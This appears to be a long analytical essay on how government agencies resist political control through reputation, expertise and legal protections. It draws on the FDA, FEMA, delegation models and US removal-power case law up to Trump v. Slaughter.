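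How well a reputation protects an agency depends on who admires the agency. Bertelli and Busuioc cite a study of agency closures by Bertelli and J. Andrew Sinclair, which found that agencies were less likely to be closed if newspapers read by the governing parties' core voters covered them. This fits the history of rural mail and food inspection, which had support from both parties.

An agency can escape control without being popular. Bertelli and Busuioc also cite Amy Zegart's work on Congress and the intelligence services. Few voters follow intelligence and the interest groups involved are weak, so members gain little by supervising spies closely (G is low). The agency's freedom could disappear as soon as a scandal makes the subject worth a politician's time.

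### The FDA as gatekeeper

The FDA grew out of Wiley's Chemistry Bureau. The 1906 law let officials act against a dangerous medicine only after it was on sale. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid, and the medicine killed about 100 people, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could usually go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days.

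In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the 60-day review period started again. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. In November doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, but by then it had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and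 some American babies were affected.

The *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page in July 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was in trouble until public alarm rescued it. Both houses passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously, and Kennedy signed them in October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The law also gave the agency more control over drug tests on people.

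As the Competitive Enterprise Institute points out, thalidomide was a safety problem, so the scandal was an odd reason to require proof that drugs work. The requirement makes more sense as an example of what a reputation can do. The FDA had just protected American families from a disaster visible in other countries, and few politicians wanted to vote against giving it more power. Carpenter calls such episodes "policy tragedies", and a reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that in his account they helped produce both the laws and the agency's reputation. His story starts before Kelsey, though, and his chapter on how drug regulation emerged covers 1947 to 1961, before the scandal broke.

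In a draft of the book's introduction, Carpenter (2007) explains why control over market entry matters so much. Most regulators act after a product is on the market, by fining the company or seizing the goods, and they need inspectors and lawyers for each case. The FDA can simply withhold approval. A company that wants approval in five years must design its trials today the way the agency prefers, so the FDA influences medical research, advertising and factories with fewer resources than most government agencies have. Its influence also reaches abroad, because the American market is the most profitable in the world and regulators in dozens of countries have modelled themselves on the FDA or defined themselves against it.

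Carpenter argues that the FDA's power and reputation reinforce each other. Control over which drugs enter the market gives the agency a chance to catch the next thalidomide, and the memory of thalidomide makes it hard for politicians to take that control away.

The FDA's reputation also limits what it can do. The agency is reluctant to withdraw a drug it has approved, since a withdrawal amounts to admitting an error. It consults public advisory committees about the riskiest drugs, and Bertelli and Busuioc cite Susan Moffitt's research on the results. Those drugs were more likely to cause safety problems later, yet the FDA was less likely to face a hostile congressional hearing about them. This suggests that public consultation protected the agency even when the decision turned out badly. Consultation may also have produced better decisions than the FDA would have made alone, so having fewer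 hearings doesn't prove that the agency escaped blame it deserved.

In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval. In 2004 critics complained instead that the agency was too lax. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA scientist told the Senate that the agency could not protect the country from another such drug. By 2007 Carpenter thought that the FDA's reputation for protecting citizens had faded. His 2010 book ends with the same conclusion, and Bertelli and Busuioc list scientists' complaints of interference and poor opinion polls among the signs of the decline. Even so, no company could sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. The agency's reputation had helped it win that power,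 but by then the power was set out in a statute, and Congress would have had to repeal the statute to remove it.

### What the measurements show

If the FDA is as independent as Carpenter says, its decisions shouldn't change much when a different party takes office. In a 2002 study of drug approvals, Carpenter found that review times did not change with the party or ideology of the president, congressional majorities or oversight committees. After controlling for many clinical factors, he found that the agency was faster to review drugs for diseases that got more media coverage and for those whose richest patient organisation had more money. The number of patient groups was also related to review times, though not linearly.

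These results fit a regulator that parties can't easily direct and that watches its audiences closely. The absence of a party effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because most presidents have no view on how quickly the FDA should review a particular arthritis drug. The link with wealth supports Bertelli and Busuioc's central worry that an agency's audiences may not represent the public. People with a common disease and a rich charity can get attention that poor patients with an obscure disease can't, and voters never chose those priorities.

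Politicians may also influence drug reviews through the budget. Carpenter et al. (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or company fees. Congress could therefore slow all drug reviews without contacting any reviewers, by letting posts go unfilled.

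Luca Bellodi, a political scientist, measured the reputation of 465 agencies in the United States and Britain over 40 years. According to a summary by Bocconi University, his software calculated how likely legislators were to mention an agency in the same context as words that suggest a high or low reputation. The scores reflected known crises. For example, the Home Office's score fell after the Windrush scandal, in which Britain wrongly treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants. The US Environmental Protection Agency's score declined steadily over 30 years.

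Members of governing parties spoke more favorably of agencies than the opposition did, but the gap was smaller for more independent agencies. This may be because cross-party respect keeps agencies independent, or because legislators have less reason to praise or attack an agency that the government doesn't run. Bellodi also finds, in preliminary work comparing US agencies before and after structural reforms, that agencies with stronger legal structures are more likely to build a good reputation. If that holds up, a leader who weakens an agency's legal position may also damage its reputation.

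Boon, Wynen and colleagues (2024), in *A reputational perspective on structural reforms*, tested whether favourable press coverage protects agencies from restructuring. They studied 14 public agencies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, from 2000 to 2015. Experts labelled 4,916 passages from three newspapers as positive, negative or neutral about an agency, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to classify the rest. They then compared each agency's coverage over the previous three years with whether the government restructured it.

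Negative coverage made an agency more likely to be restructured up to a point, after which the likelihood fell again. The fall might be explained by bodies like tax authorities, which people dislike but accept as necessary. Positive coverage made no difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that a good reputation protects an agency.

The study has several weaknesses as a test of that idea. The sample is small, with only 120 observations from 12 agencies in one of the main models. The researchers also counted new tasks as reforms, though a government may give an agency new tasks because it trusts the agency. But there is a plausible reason for the result. Newspaper readers may think well of a transport agency and still do nothing when the minister reorganises it, which leaves both p and C close to zero. Carpenter's successful agencies had women's clubs, merchants and doctors who wrote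 to their congressmen, and favourable articles don't measure that kind of support.

### How FEMA and the Topographical Engineers lost their protection

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates US disaster relief, had a terrible reputation in the early 1990s. A congressional committee called it a "federal turkey farm", and some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) traces how this changed, using interviews with 23 senior staff and a comparison of the numbers of favourable and hostile newspaper editorials. James Lee Witt, the director from 1993 to 2001, concentrated on responding quickly to natural disasters and drew on the growing profession of emergency managers. President Clinton later called FEMA the most popular agency in the federal government.

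Wiley and Pinchot built their own followings and used them against politicians, while Witt won this support by helping politicians look good. A congressman whose district had flooded could take credit for fast federal help. Roberts adds that Witt was lucky to face no catastrophic disaster in his eight years, and that federal disaster spending rose over the same period.

FEMA's reputation protected it at first. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House and FEMA's own political leadership wanted the agency to put terrorism first, but they backed down, and FEMA carried on much as before. It lost its separate status in March 2003, when it joined the new Department of Homeland Security. In 2004, Roberts still saw FEMA as an agency whose reputation let it resist its political leaders.

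President George W. Bush appointed his former campaign manager to run FEMA, followed by Michael Brown, who had spent years working for a horse breeders' association. In July 2005 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would move FEMA's preparedness work elsewhere. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans the next month, and television showed people waiting for days without food or water. More than a thousand people died in the storm and its aftermath, and Brown resigned within two weeks. FEMA had few organised allies. Members of Congress had supported it because its work helped them with voters, but after Katrina they gained more by attacking it.

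In 2006 Congress gave FEMA more legal protection within the Department of Homeland Security. In *Private Choices, Public Harms*, Roberts lists political appointments and the competing demands of security among the continuing strains on disaster agencies. When Legal Planet published *Yes, Secretary Noem, We Really Do Need FEMA* in November 2025, the homeland security secretary and a panel chosen by President Trump disagreed about the agency's future.

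A reputation can also outlast the ability behind it. Bertelli and Busuioc give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which other regulators admired for its "light touch" before the 2008 crisis. The agency failed to notice how fragile the bank Northern Rock was, and the government later abolished the agency. An agency can lose its staff in a few months, and outsiders may not notice until the next emergency. A leader who quietly weakens an agency therefore faces little resistance at first and can later cite its failure as a reason to weaken it further.

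The Army's Topographical Engineers had autonomy because of their knowledge of the West, but they lost that autonomy while they were still very capable. Congress made them a separate corps in 1838, and under Colonel John Abert they mapped much of the region. In 1853 Congress ordered surveys for a railway to the Pacific, and northern and southern politicians each wanted the line for their own region. Jefferson Davis, the secretary of war, created a separate office for the surveys, which included some of Abert's officers but reported to Davis himself. The surveys found several workable routes, and Davis, a Mississippian, recommended the southern one. In 1863 Congress merged the corps into the larger Corps of Engineers.

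Davis still needed experts, but he could choose the officers he wanted and put them under his own control without relying on Abert. Abert had no outside coalition strong enough to deter him.

### Patrons and outside allies under a captured leader

Some agencies are independent of everyone except the leader who protects them. Caughey and colleagues cite Ben Ross Schneider's study of Mexican and Brazilian officials in this position. Interfering with them could be very damaging for anyone but the president, because it meant a quarrel with him.

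Having the president as an agency's patron is the worst arrangement if he is captured. Whoever controls him can direct the agency through him, and the protection that once kept lobbyists out now keeps out legislators who might object. Other politicians could at least interfere with a weak agency that had no patron.

The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell describes small state offices in Ghana that perform far better than the government around them. They concentrate scarce skilled staff and maintain their own working habits. Such staff might object to a harmful order that a patron's personal followers would carry out. But such an office depends on choosing its own recruits, and if it has few defenders outside government, a president can end its control over hiring with one appointment.

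Agencies with strong outside support would probably hold out longer against political interference. A new president doesn't control the American Medical Association or the readers of a farming newspaper, and nobody can quickly dismiss a coalition of a hundred organisations. Officials can also take their warnings to these supporters, as Pinchot's staff did in 1910.

Outside support also has dangers. Caughey and colleagues warn that agencies often escape politicians only to fall under the control of other interests. An inspectorate that relies on haulage firms to protect it from the minister will find it hard to close a bridge that they use. Someone trying to capture the agency might also work through those allies, for instance by offering them a contract or a tax cut in return for silence, which would be easier than defeating them in public.

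Even broad support may not stop a leader who is willing to accept the backlash. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and did not reinstate them despite protests from doctors' organisations.

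## Expertise as a source of leverage over leaders

A leader who can ignore an agency's supporters may still need what its staff know. In *Bureaucracy*, written in the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber compared the political master dealing with his officials to "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums.

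Weber considered an absolute monarch weaker against expert officials than a constitutional one. A constitutional king hears public criticism of his officials and can use it to check what they tell him, whereas an absolute king gets all his information from the officials. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose angry decrees on abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. But the officials' power did not come from their knowledge alone, since landowners who depended on serf labour also opposed the change, and Frederick needed their sons as army officers.

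Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber accepts that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, but he thinks officials defend it far beyond those fields and prefer a parliament that knows little. Under a captured leader, this secrecy makes it harder for the captor to understand the agency, but also harder for legislators and journalists to notice that the agency has changed course.

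### Three kinds of expertise

An agency has at least three kinds of expert knowledge, which Weber treats as one. A leader can get around some of them much more easily than others.

The Bridge Inspectorate has information, such as which bridges have cracks and how fast the cracks are growing, that a minister may need only one honest report to get. Callander points out in *A Theory of Policy Expertise* that formal models usually treat all expertise this way, so in these models a single recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. If the inspectorate recommends closing 21 bridges, and the minister knows that it always recommends one too many, he can close 20 and no longer needs its opinion.

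Callander argues that on complex issues, an agency can share its recommendation and still keep its influence. Suppose an inspectorate recommends a bridge repair plan with forty connected steps. The minister would like a slightly cheaper plan, but he can't tell which steps he could leave out without weakening the bridge. He has learned that one plan works but very little about the others, so he still depends on the inspectorate's advice.

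The inspectorate's staff also know how to close a main road overnight without stranding ambulances, and how to get 400 engineers to grade a crack in the same way. Much of this know-how exists as habits and working relationships, which nobody can write down in a memo for the minister. Know-how gives officials leverage even over a minister who has made up his mind, because he still needs them to carry out the decision.

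Knowledge of law and procedure covers which statute permits a closure, how much notice the inspectorate must give and what written record a judge will expect. This knowledge can matter more than information, as it did in a dispute over the 2020 US census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the census to ask everyone about citizenship. Experts at the Census Bureau told him that the question would discourage people from responding and that existing government records would give better data. He went ahead anyway. In 2019 the Supreme Court accepted that Ross could reject this advice, but it blocked the question because it found that his stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, was contrived. The administration gave up two weeks later. Lawyers who understood the procedure better might have helped him win, so such knowledge can help a leader as easily as it can obstruct him.

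### When a leader does better to defer

Political scientists and economists use models of delegation to work out when a leader should let a better-informed agency decide. In a simple version, the right number of bridges to close changes from year to year. It averages 20, with a variance S of 4, so it is typically about 2 away from the average. The minister knows only the average, while the inspectorate knows the right number each year but is more cautious and always closes b = 1 more bridge than he would like.

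The minister's loss is the square of the gap between the number of bridges closed and the right number. If he decides alone, he does best to close 20 every year, and his expected loss is the variance of the right number, 4. If the inspectorate decides, the gap is always 1, so his loss is 1. He should therefore defer to the inspectorate, as he should whenever the square of its bias, b², is less than the variance, S. Here that means any bias smaller than 2. If the inspectorate closed 3 bridges too many, his loss would be 9, and he would do better to decide alone.

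The minister might instead ask the inspectorate for the number and then decide for himself. But if he subtracts one from whatever it tells him, the inspectorate will learn to add two, and soon he can't rely on any exact figure. He can still get cruder information. If the right number is equally likely to be anywhere between about 16.5 and 23.5, the inspectorate can credibly say only whether it is below or above 18. The minister then closes about 17 bridges or about 21. When the right number is exactly 18, the inspectorate would like 19, which is halfway between his two responses, so it has no reason to misreport which side of 18 the number is on. The minister's expected loss from this arrangement is 2.

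| Who decides | How the loss arises | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The minister, knowing only the average | S | 4 |
| The minister, after asking the inspectorate | Only a crude signal gets through | 2 |
| The inspectorate | b² | 1 |
| An inspectorate that also knows only the average | S + b² | 5 |

Dessein (2002) proves in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a leader would rather delegate a decision than ask for advice, unless their aims conflict too much relative to the leader's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the leader worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An agency that expects a veto has reason to propose whatever the leader will accept.

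Squaring the loss makes large mistakes count heavily, which favours the agency. But *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on the leader's dislike of risk. If the minister's loss were just the number of bridges he was out by, he would lose about 1.7 by deciding alone and 1 by deferring, so he would still defer.

The leader's aims matter much more. Suppose someone gains control of the minister and wants him to close six bridges fewer than the right number. The inspectorate now closes seven more than his target, so letting it decide would give him a loss of 49. He stops deferring to it and closes 14 bridges every year. Judged by his original aims, that policy has an expected loss of 40, compared with 1 under the inspectorate. If the person controlling him wants no closures at all, the condition of the bridges no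 longer affects what the minister wants to do, and the inspectorate's information is useless to him.

Information therefore protects an agency mainly against leaders whose aims are fairly close to its own. But its know-how can still constrain a captor with complicated aims. Someone who wanted the minister to build a secret surveillance system into every bridge would need engineers who could make it work, and some of them might refuse or tell a newspaper.

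### Why officials take the trouble to learn

The model assumes that the inspectorate already knows more than the minister. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask what leads officials to acquire that knowledge. Much of what an official learns, such as how the agency's records work or the details of its policies, is worth little to any other employer. She may spend years learning it and then lose her job, or keep the job and watch politicians use her knowledge for policies she dislikes. An official who expects this, which economists call a hold-up problem, may decide not to acquire the knowledge.

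Gailmard and Patty's two-period model has a legislature and an official. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about material rewards, and the legislature can't tell which. The official chooses whether to make the effort to become an expert, and the legislature chooses how much discretion over policy to give the official. In the second period private employers pay more than the government, so slackers leave. Since expertise would bring them nothing, they never acquire it. Zealots may accept lower pay in return for influence over policy.

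A simplified example with invented numbers shows how job security affects an engineer's decision to learn her work. The burden of learning it is 5. Her knowledge lets her improve policy this year, which is worth 2 to her. If she keeps her post next year, the minister gives her more freedom, worth 6 to her, but she earns 1 less than she would at a private firm. If p is her chance of keeping the post, the benefit of learning is 2 + 5p. She learns if p = 0.9, when the benefit is 6.5, but not if p = 0.5, when it is only 4.5.

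Job security alone won't persuade her to learn either. If the minister guarantees her post but gives her no say over policy, she will prefer the private firm next year, so learning is worth only 2. Gailmard and Patty conclude that officials need both a secure job and the prospect of influence.

Removing protection from dismissal can then start a decline in which each step looks like good management. Engineers who expect to be dismissed stop learning. An inspectorate that knows only the average is worse than the minister's own guess, because it makes the same errors and is also biased (the 5 in the table). The minister now has a sound reason to take decisions away from it, which gives the next group of engineers even less reason to learn. Gailmard and Patty describe the same spiral and argue that it would happen even if a patronage system hired the same people as a merit system.

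The model in Gailmard and Patty's "Slackers and Zealots" has only two outcomes. In the first, called a regime of clerkship, nobody becomes an expert, everybody leaves after a short time, and the legislature gives officials no choice over policy. In the second, "politicized competence", the zealots, who care about policy, become experts, stay, and bend policy somewhat towards their own views. The model rules out neutral experts who carry out whatever the legislature wants, because people without policy views have no reason to become experts. A leader who wants expert officials therefore has to accept some bias in policy.

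Leaders don't always want expert officials. Gailmard and Patty expect a legislature to prefer clerks where policy involves little uncertainty, as in paying out a fixed benefit, or where officials' views are very far from its own. Congress's tight control of the Interior Department's pension work fits this prediction. The argument also implies that a leader can strip protection from some offices without losing much.

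The model leaves out some things that could sustain expertise without tenure. It rules out bonuses for learning, partly because the US civil service had rarely used them, and it gives officials no professional loyalties. Fukuyama points out that most professional training teaches norms of service, such as a doctor's duty to put the patient first, and that organisations give professionals more discretion in the hope that these norms will guide them when nobody is watching. Engineers with such norms might keep their skills up to date under a hostile minister, at least for a while.

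How long they would stay depends partly on whether another employer wants their skills. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) also assume that politicians can't make a binding promise not to meddle. In their model, rules on pay and promotion can partly make up for this and keep policy-minded officials learning, but the rules need to be quite different in agencies whose expertise is valued in the private sector. A financial regulator can take what she knows to a bank, so she risks less by refusing an order, but a leader can also drive her out more easily.

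Because these models concern the incentive to learn, they predict a gradual loss of expertise. A president who reclassifies career posts so that he can dismiss their holders at will gets more obedience immediately, from people who learned their jobs under the old rules. Expertise declines later, as those people leave and their replacements learn less. A leader who has a short time in office, or who is controlled by an interest that doesn't care how well the agency works, has little reason to worry about that decline.

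### What politicisation does to agencies

Evidence from the United States suggests that career officials run programmes better than political appointees do. David Lewis (2007) used the grades that George W. Bush's budget office gave federal programmes for their purpose, planning, management and results. Programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs received lower grades than those under career officials. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither was related to the grades. Career chiefs had spent longer in their posts and had more experience of running their bureaus, and both were linked to better grades. This roughly fits Gailmard and Patty's argument about job-specific expertise.

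Brierley and colleagues cite a later study by Gallo and Lewis, which found that programme managers who got their jobs through patronage also received lower ratings. The White House had no obvious reason to mark down its own appointees. But presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble or that they want to shrink, and those programmes would have scored badly under any manager.

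Close elections give a cleaner comparison, because towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost should otherwise be similar to towns where it narrowly won. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco compared such towns in Brazil. When a new party took over, more teachers and head teachers left the municipal schools, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Schools outside the mayor's control showed no such change. Brierley and colleagues also cite Guillermo Toral's finding that health workers left and services got worse after Brazilian mayors lost elections.

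Political control isn't always harmful in these studies. Toral also found that schools did worse when their politically appointed directors lost their connections to the local government, which suggests that the connections had been useful. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and compared the same procurement officers under presidents of both parties. Cost overruns on contracts were about 8 percent higher than average when the officer's party differed from the president's, perhaps because those officers were less motivated. A president can fairly argue from this that experts who dislike his policies do worse work for him.

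Evidence on whether politicisation drives experts out is more mixed. Spenkuch and his colleagues found no general pattern of civil servants leaving when the presidency changed party. Using records from 1988 to 2011, Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis did find more departures among senior career officials after presidential elections, especially from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. The two results are compatible because senior officials are the ones with influence to lose. In a survey of federal executives, Mark Richardson (2019) linked politicisation to more intended departures and less investment in expertise. This supports Gailmard and Patty's mechanism, although officials who say they will leave often stay.

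In 2019 the Department of Agriculture told most of the staff of two research agencies to move from Washington to the Kansas City area. Most of them refused and left, so nobody had to dismiss them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later found that staff numbers and output had largely recovered after two years, but that most of the staff were new and less experienced. The recovery is evidence against the strongest claims about the harm done by losing expertise, though output figures might not show a decline in the quality of the advice.

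Bersch and Fukuyama, whose Brazilian survey found that officials rated independent agencies more highly, also studied whether the effect of independence depends on an agency's capacity. As CDDRL describes, they measured capacity by an agency's resources, salaries, the length of officials' careers and the share of staff in core or expert careers. They also used administrative records on more than 326,000 officials in the 95 most important federal agencies. The link between independence and perceived quality remained after they allowed for party membership, type of appointment, years of service and the agency's budget and size. The effects of both independence and discretion varied with capacity. Bersch and Fukuyama had expected that a low-capacity agency might even improve with less independence, for example if politicians could appoint well-qualified people to run it.

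They think independence helps in Brazil because presidents govern through coalitions of many parties, each of which would otherwise pull agencies in its own direction. A country with one disciplined governing party might benefit less. The survey also can't establish that independence makes agencies good. Carpenter's history suggests that good agencies win independence, which would produce the same pattern.

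### Leaders who manage without their experts

Officials have a reason to exaggerate how much leaders need them. For example, Postmaster General Bissell's guess at the cost of rural mail delivery helped delay the service for years.

Weber himself denied that being indispensable makes a group powerful. He observed that ancient economies could not have functioned without slaves, yet slaves had no power. He also thought a modern bureaucracy would work for anyone who gained control of the top, so an enemy who occupied the country would need to replace only the highest officials. Most officials live on their salaries, and a ruler can always find ambitious people who want their jobs. Weber thought only officials with independent wealth, from a class whose support the ruler needed, could sustain their defiance. In 1899, for example, landowning officials who sat in parliament opposed a canal that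 the German emperor wanted, and the government suspended them only temporarily.

About 13,000 US air traffic controllers tested whether the government could do without them by going on strike in August 1981. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the strikers lost their union. Supervisors, military controllers and those who hadn't joined the strike kept most flights going, but airlines had to accept fewer flights during the years the government needed to rebuild the workforce. The strikers' expertise was expensive to replace, but they had misjudged how much disruption the president would accept.

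American officials in Iraq made the opposite mistake in 2003 by removing managers, most of whom Weber's occupier would have kept. They barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs, along with any party members in the top three layers of management in each ministry. Tens of thousands of people lost their posts, and ministries struggled to provide basic services.

Leaders can replace information more easily than know-how. Roosevelt turned to Remsen's board when he doubted Wiley's chemistry, and Jefferson Davis set up his own office for the railway surveys. Weber describes an older method in which monarchs kept councils of experts and used each expert to check the others. These councils faded once rulers valued quick, unified decisions over thorough preparation.

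An outside adviser can reduce an agency's leverage without knowing as much as the agency. In the bridge example, the minister's loss is 1 when the inspectorate decides. If a consultant, a rival agency or an AI system reduces his uncertainty from 4 to 0.5, he is better off deciding for himself, even though the inspectorate still knows more than the adviser.

This works only if the adviser doesn't have a larger lean of its own. Weber thought that private firms knew more about their own business than officials did, because a miscalculation can ruin a firm, while an error in official statistics doesn't directly hurt the official responsible. Firms are therefore the obvious alternative source of advice on many subjects, but they have strong reasons to slant it. A haulage company that knew every bridge perfectly but had a lean of 3 would leave the minister with a loss of 9.

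A leader may also choose an adviser because of its leanings. In 1976 the US government let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess the CIA's evidence on Soviet military strength. Critics had complained that the CIA understated the Soviet threat, and most of the panel's members agreed with them. Their report was much more alarming than the CIA's estimates, and later evidence showed that it had greatly overestimated several Soviet weapons programmes. Although the CIA had better access to information, officials could still get a second opinion that some of them preferred.

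The kind of appointee also affects how much a president depends on career staff. Lindsey Gailmard (2023), in a doctoral thesis at Caltech, argues that appointees who manage agencies, including Senate-confirmed officials and political members of the Senior Executive Service, must rely on the expertise and effort of the career officials below them. Schedule C appointees, who hold confidential or policymaking posts directly under another appointee, may instead substitute for career officials' expertise.

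A few dozen such aides can supply a leader with analysis and legal arguments, but they can't inspect bridges. They are most useful when the leader wants an agency to stop doing something. Four loyal lawyers could draft orders to reopen every closed bridge, but a minister who wanted to close a different set safely would still need the engineers.

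## Legal protection from dismissal and direction

Even when a minister does not need an agency's expertise, the law may stop him from dismissing its head or making its decisions himself. Lawmakers can provide this protection in several ways, each of which blocks a different kind of interference.

### What each device blocks

For-cause protection stops a leader from dismissing an official over a policy disagreement. In 1914 Congress gave this protection to the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The rule did not protect their decisions, and a president could still ask Congress to cut the FTC's budget or powers.

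A fixed term sets the date when a leader can next choose an official, but without for-cause protection the leader can dismiss the official sooner. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve a set number of years unless the president removed him earlier. The Comptroller would have depended on the president throughout his term and on the Senate at each reappointment.

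Staggered terms stop a leader from replacing a whole board at once. Suppose the Bridge Inspectorate has a board of five members on five-year terms, with one term ending each year. If all five oppose a new minister and he can't dismiss them, he has to wait until his third year to appoint a majority. At the FTC, where terms last seven years, a seat opens about every 17 months, so a president fills about three seats in a four-year term. Resignations usually speed this up.

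Party-balance rules stop a leader from filling every seat with supporters. No more than three FTC commissioners may belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Minority-party commissioners rarely win votes, but they see the files and can publish their objections. The law limits the number of commissioners from the president's party but does not require any from the other party, so a leader who can dismiss the minority members may leave their seats empty.

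Some boards can't act without a quorum, a minimum number of members. The requirement stops one or two loyalists from making all the decisions, but it also lets a leader paralyse an agency by dismissing members and not replacing them. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, had no quorum for most of 2025.

Self-funding protects an agency from the legislators who set budgets each year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But the bureau's head has to ask for the money, and in February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had made acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter.

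Tenure protects the career staff who hold an agency's know-how. A 1912 law barred the federal government from dismissing most merit-hired staff without cause, and required it to give them written reasons and a chance to reply. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 set up the current system, in which most dismissed employees can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Managers can still move a protected official to another job or stop asking her opinion.

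Fewer American rules protect agencies from direction than from dismissal. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent regulators to send their major rules to the White House for review and to follow his and the attorney general's reading of the law. A commissioner who could be dismissed only for cause could have refused and kept her job.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The US Constitution says how the president appoints senior officials but not how he removes them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Chief Justice Taft, who as president had dismissed Pinchot, wrote the opinion.

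Nine years later the Court limited that ruling. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term and without giving a legal cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because it only helped Congress by making reports and the courts by hearing cases.

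Congress set up many more boards on this basis, but the Court gradually stopped accepting the reasoning. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive even in 1935. In 2020 it struck down for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not allege misconduct. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement in July because the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same commission. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reported in September that the Supreme Court had let the dismissal stand while it considered the case. The precedent no longer kept Slaughter in her job, although the Court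 had not overruled it.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts argues that the president needs other officials to help carry out the laws using his power, and can't answer for them unless he can dismiss them. He adds that the first Congress accepted this in 1789. He finds that the FTC clearly uses executive power, because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court, under about 80 statutes. He concludes that almost nothing remains of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, and overrules whatever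 does.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent. She pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that its drafters didn't debate the subject. She argued that the founders and later judges held a much wider range of opinions than Roberts allowed, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

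The majority's rule depends on what the first Congress decided about removal in 1789. If it decided that no law can limit the president's removal power, for-cause protection for the FTC was always invalid. If it decided only that the president may remove officials when no law addresses removal, Congress was free to add conditions later. The debate was mostly about whether the president needed the Senate's consent or a grant of power from Congress, and the bills concerned cabinet departments, so it is weaker evidence about a regulatory commission than Roberts suggests. Madison did say, however, that the legislature had no right to reduce the power.

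### Which bodies the ruling exposes

*Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, cites Justice Elena Kagan's count of as many as 48 agencies with for-cause protection like the FTC's. They include the National Labor Relations Board, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but any board that makes rules for private parties or brings cases against them will find it hard to argue that it is different.

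Sotomayor also warned that party balance and other features would lose their effect without removal protection. According to Cleary Gottlieb, many such agencies were already operating with one or two commissioners from the same party.

The Court said it was not deciding the position of specialised courts outside the main judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Sotomayor asked why Tax Court judges should be protected from dismissal if an agency's in-house decisions count as executive power. The Court also excluded the Federal Reserve from its ruling, and in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors.

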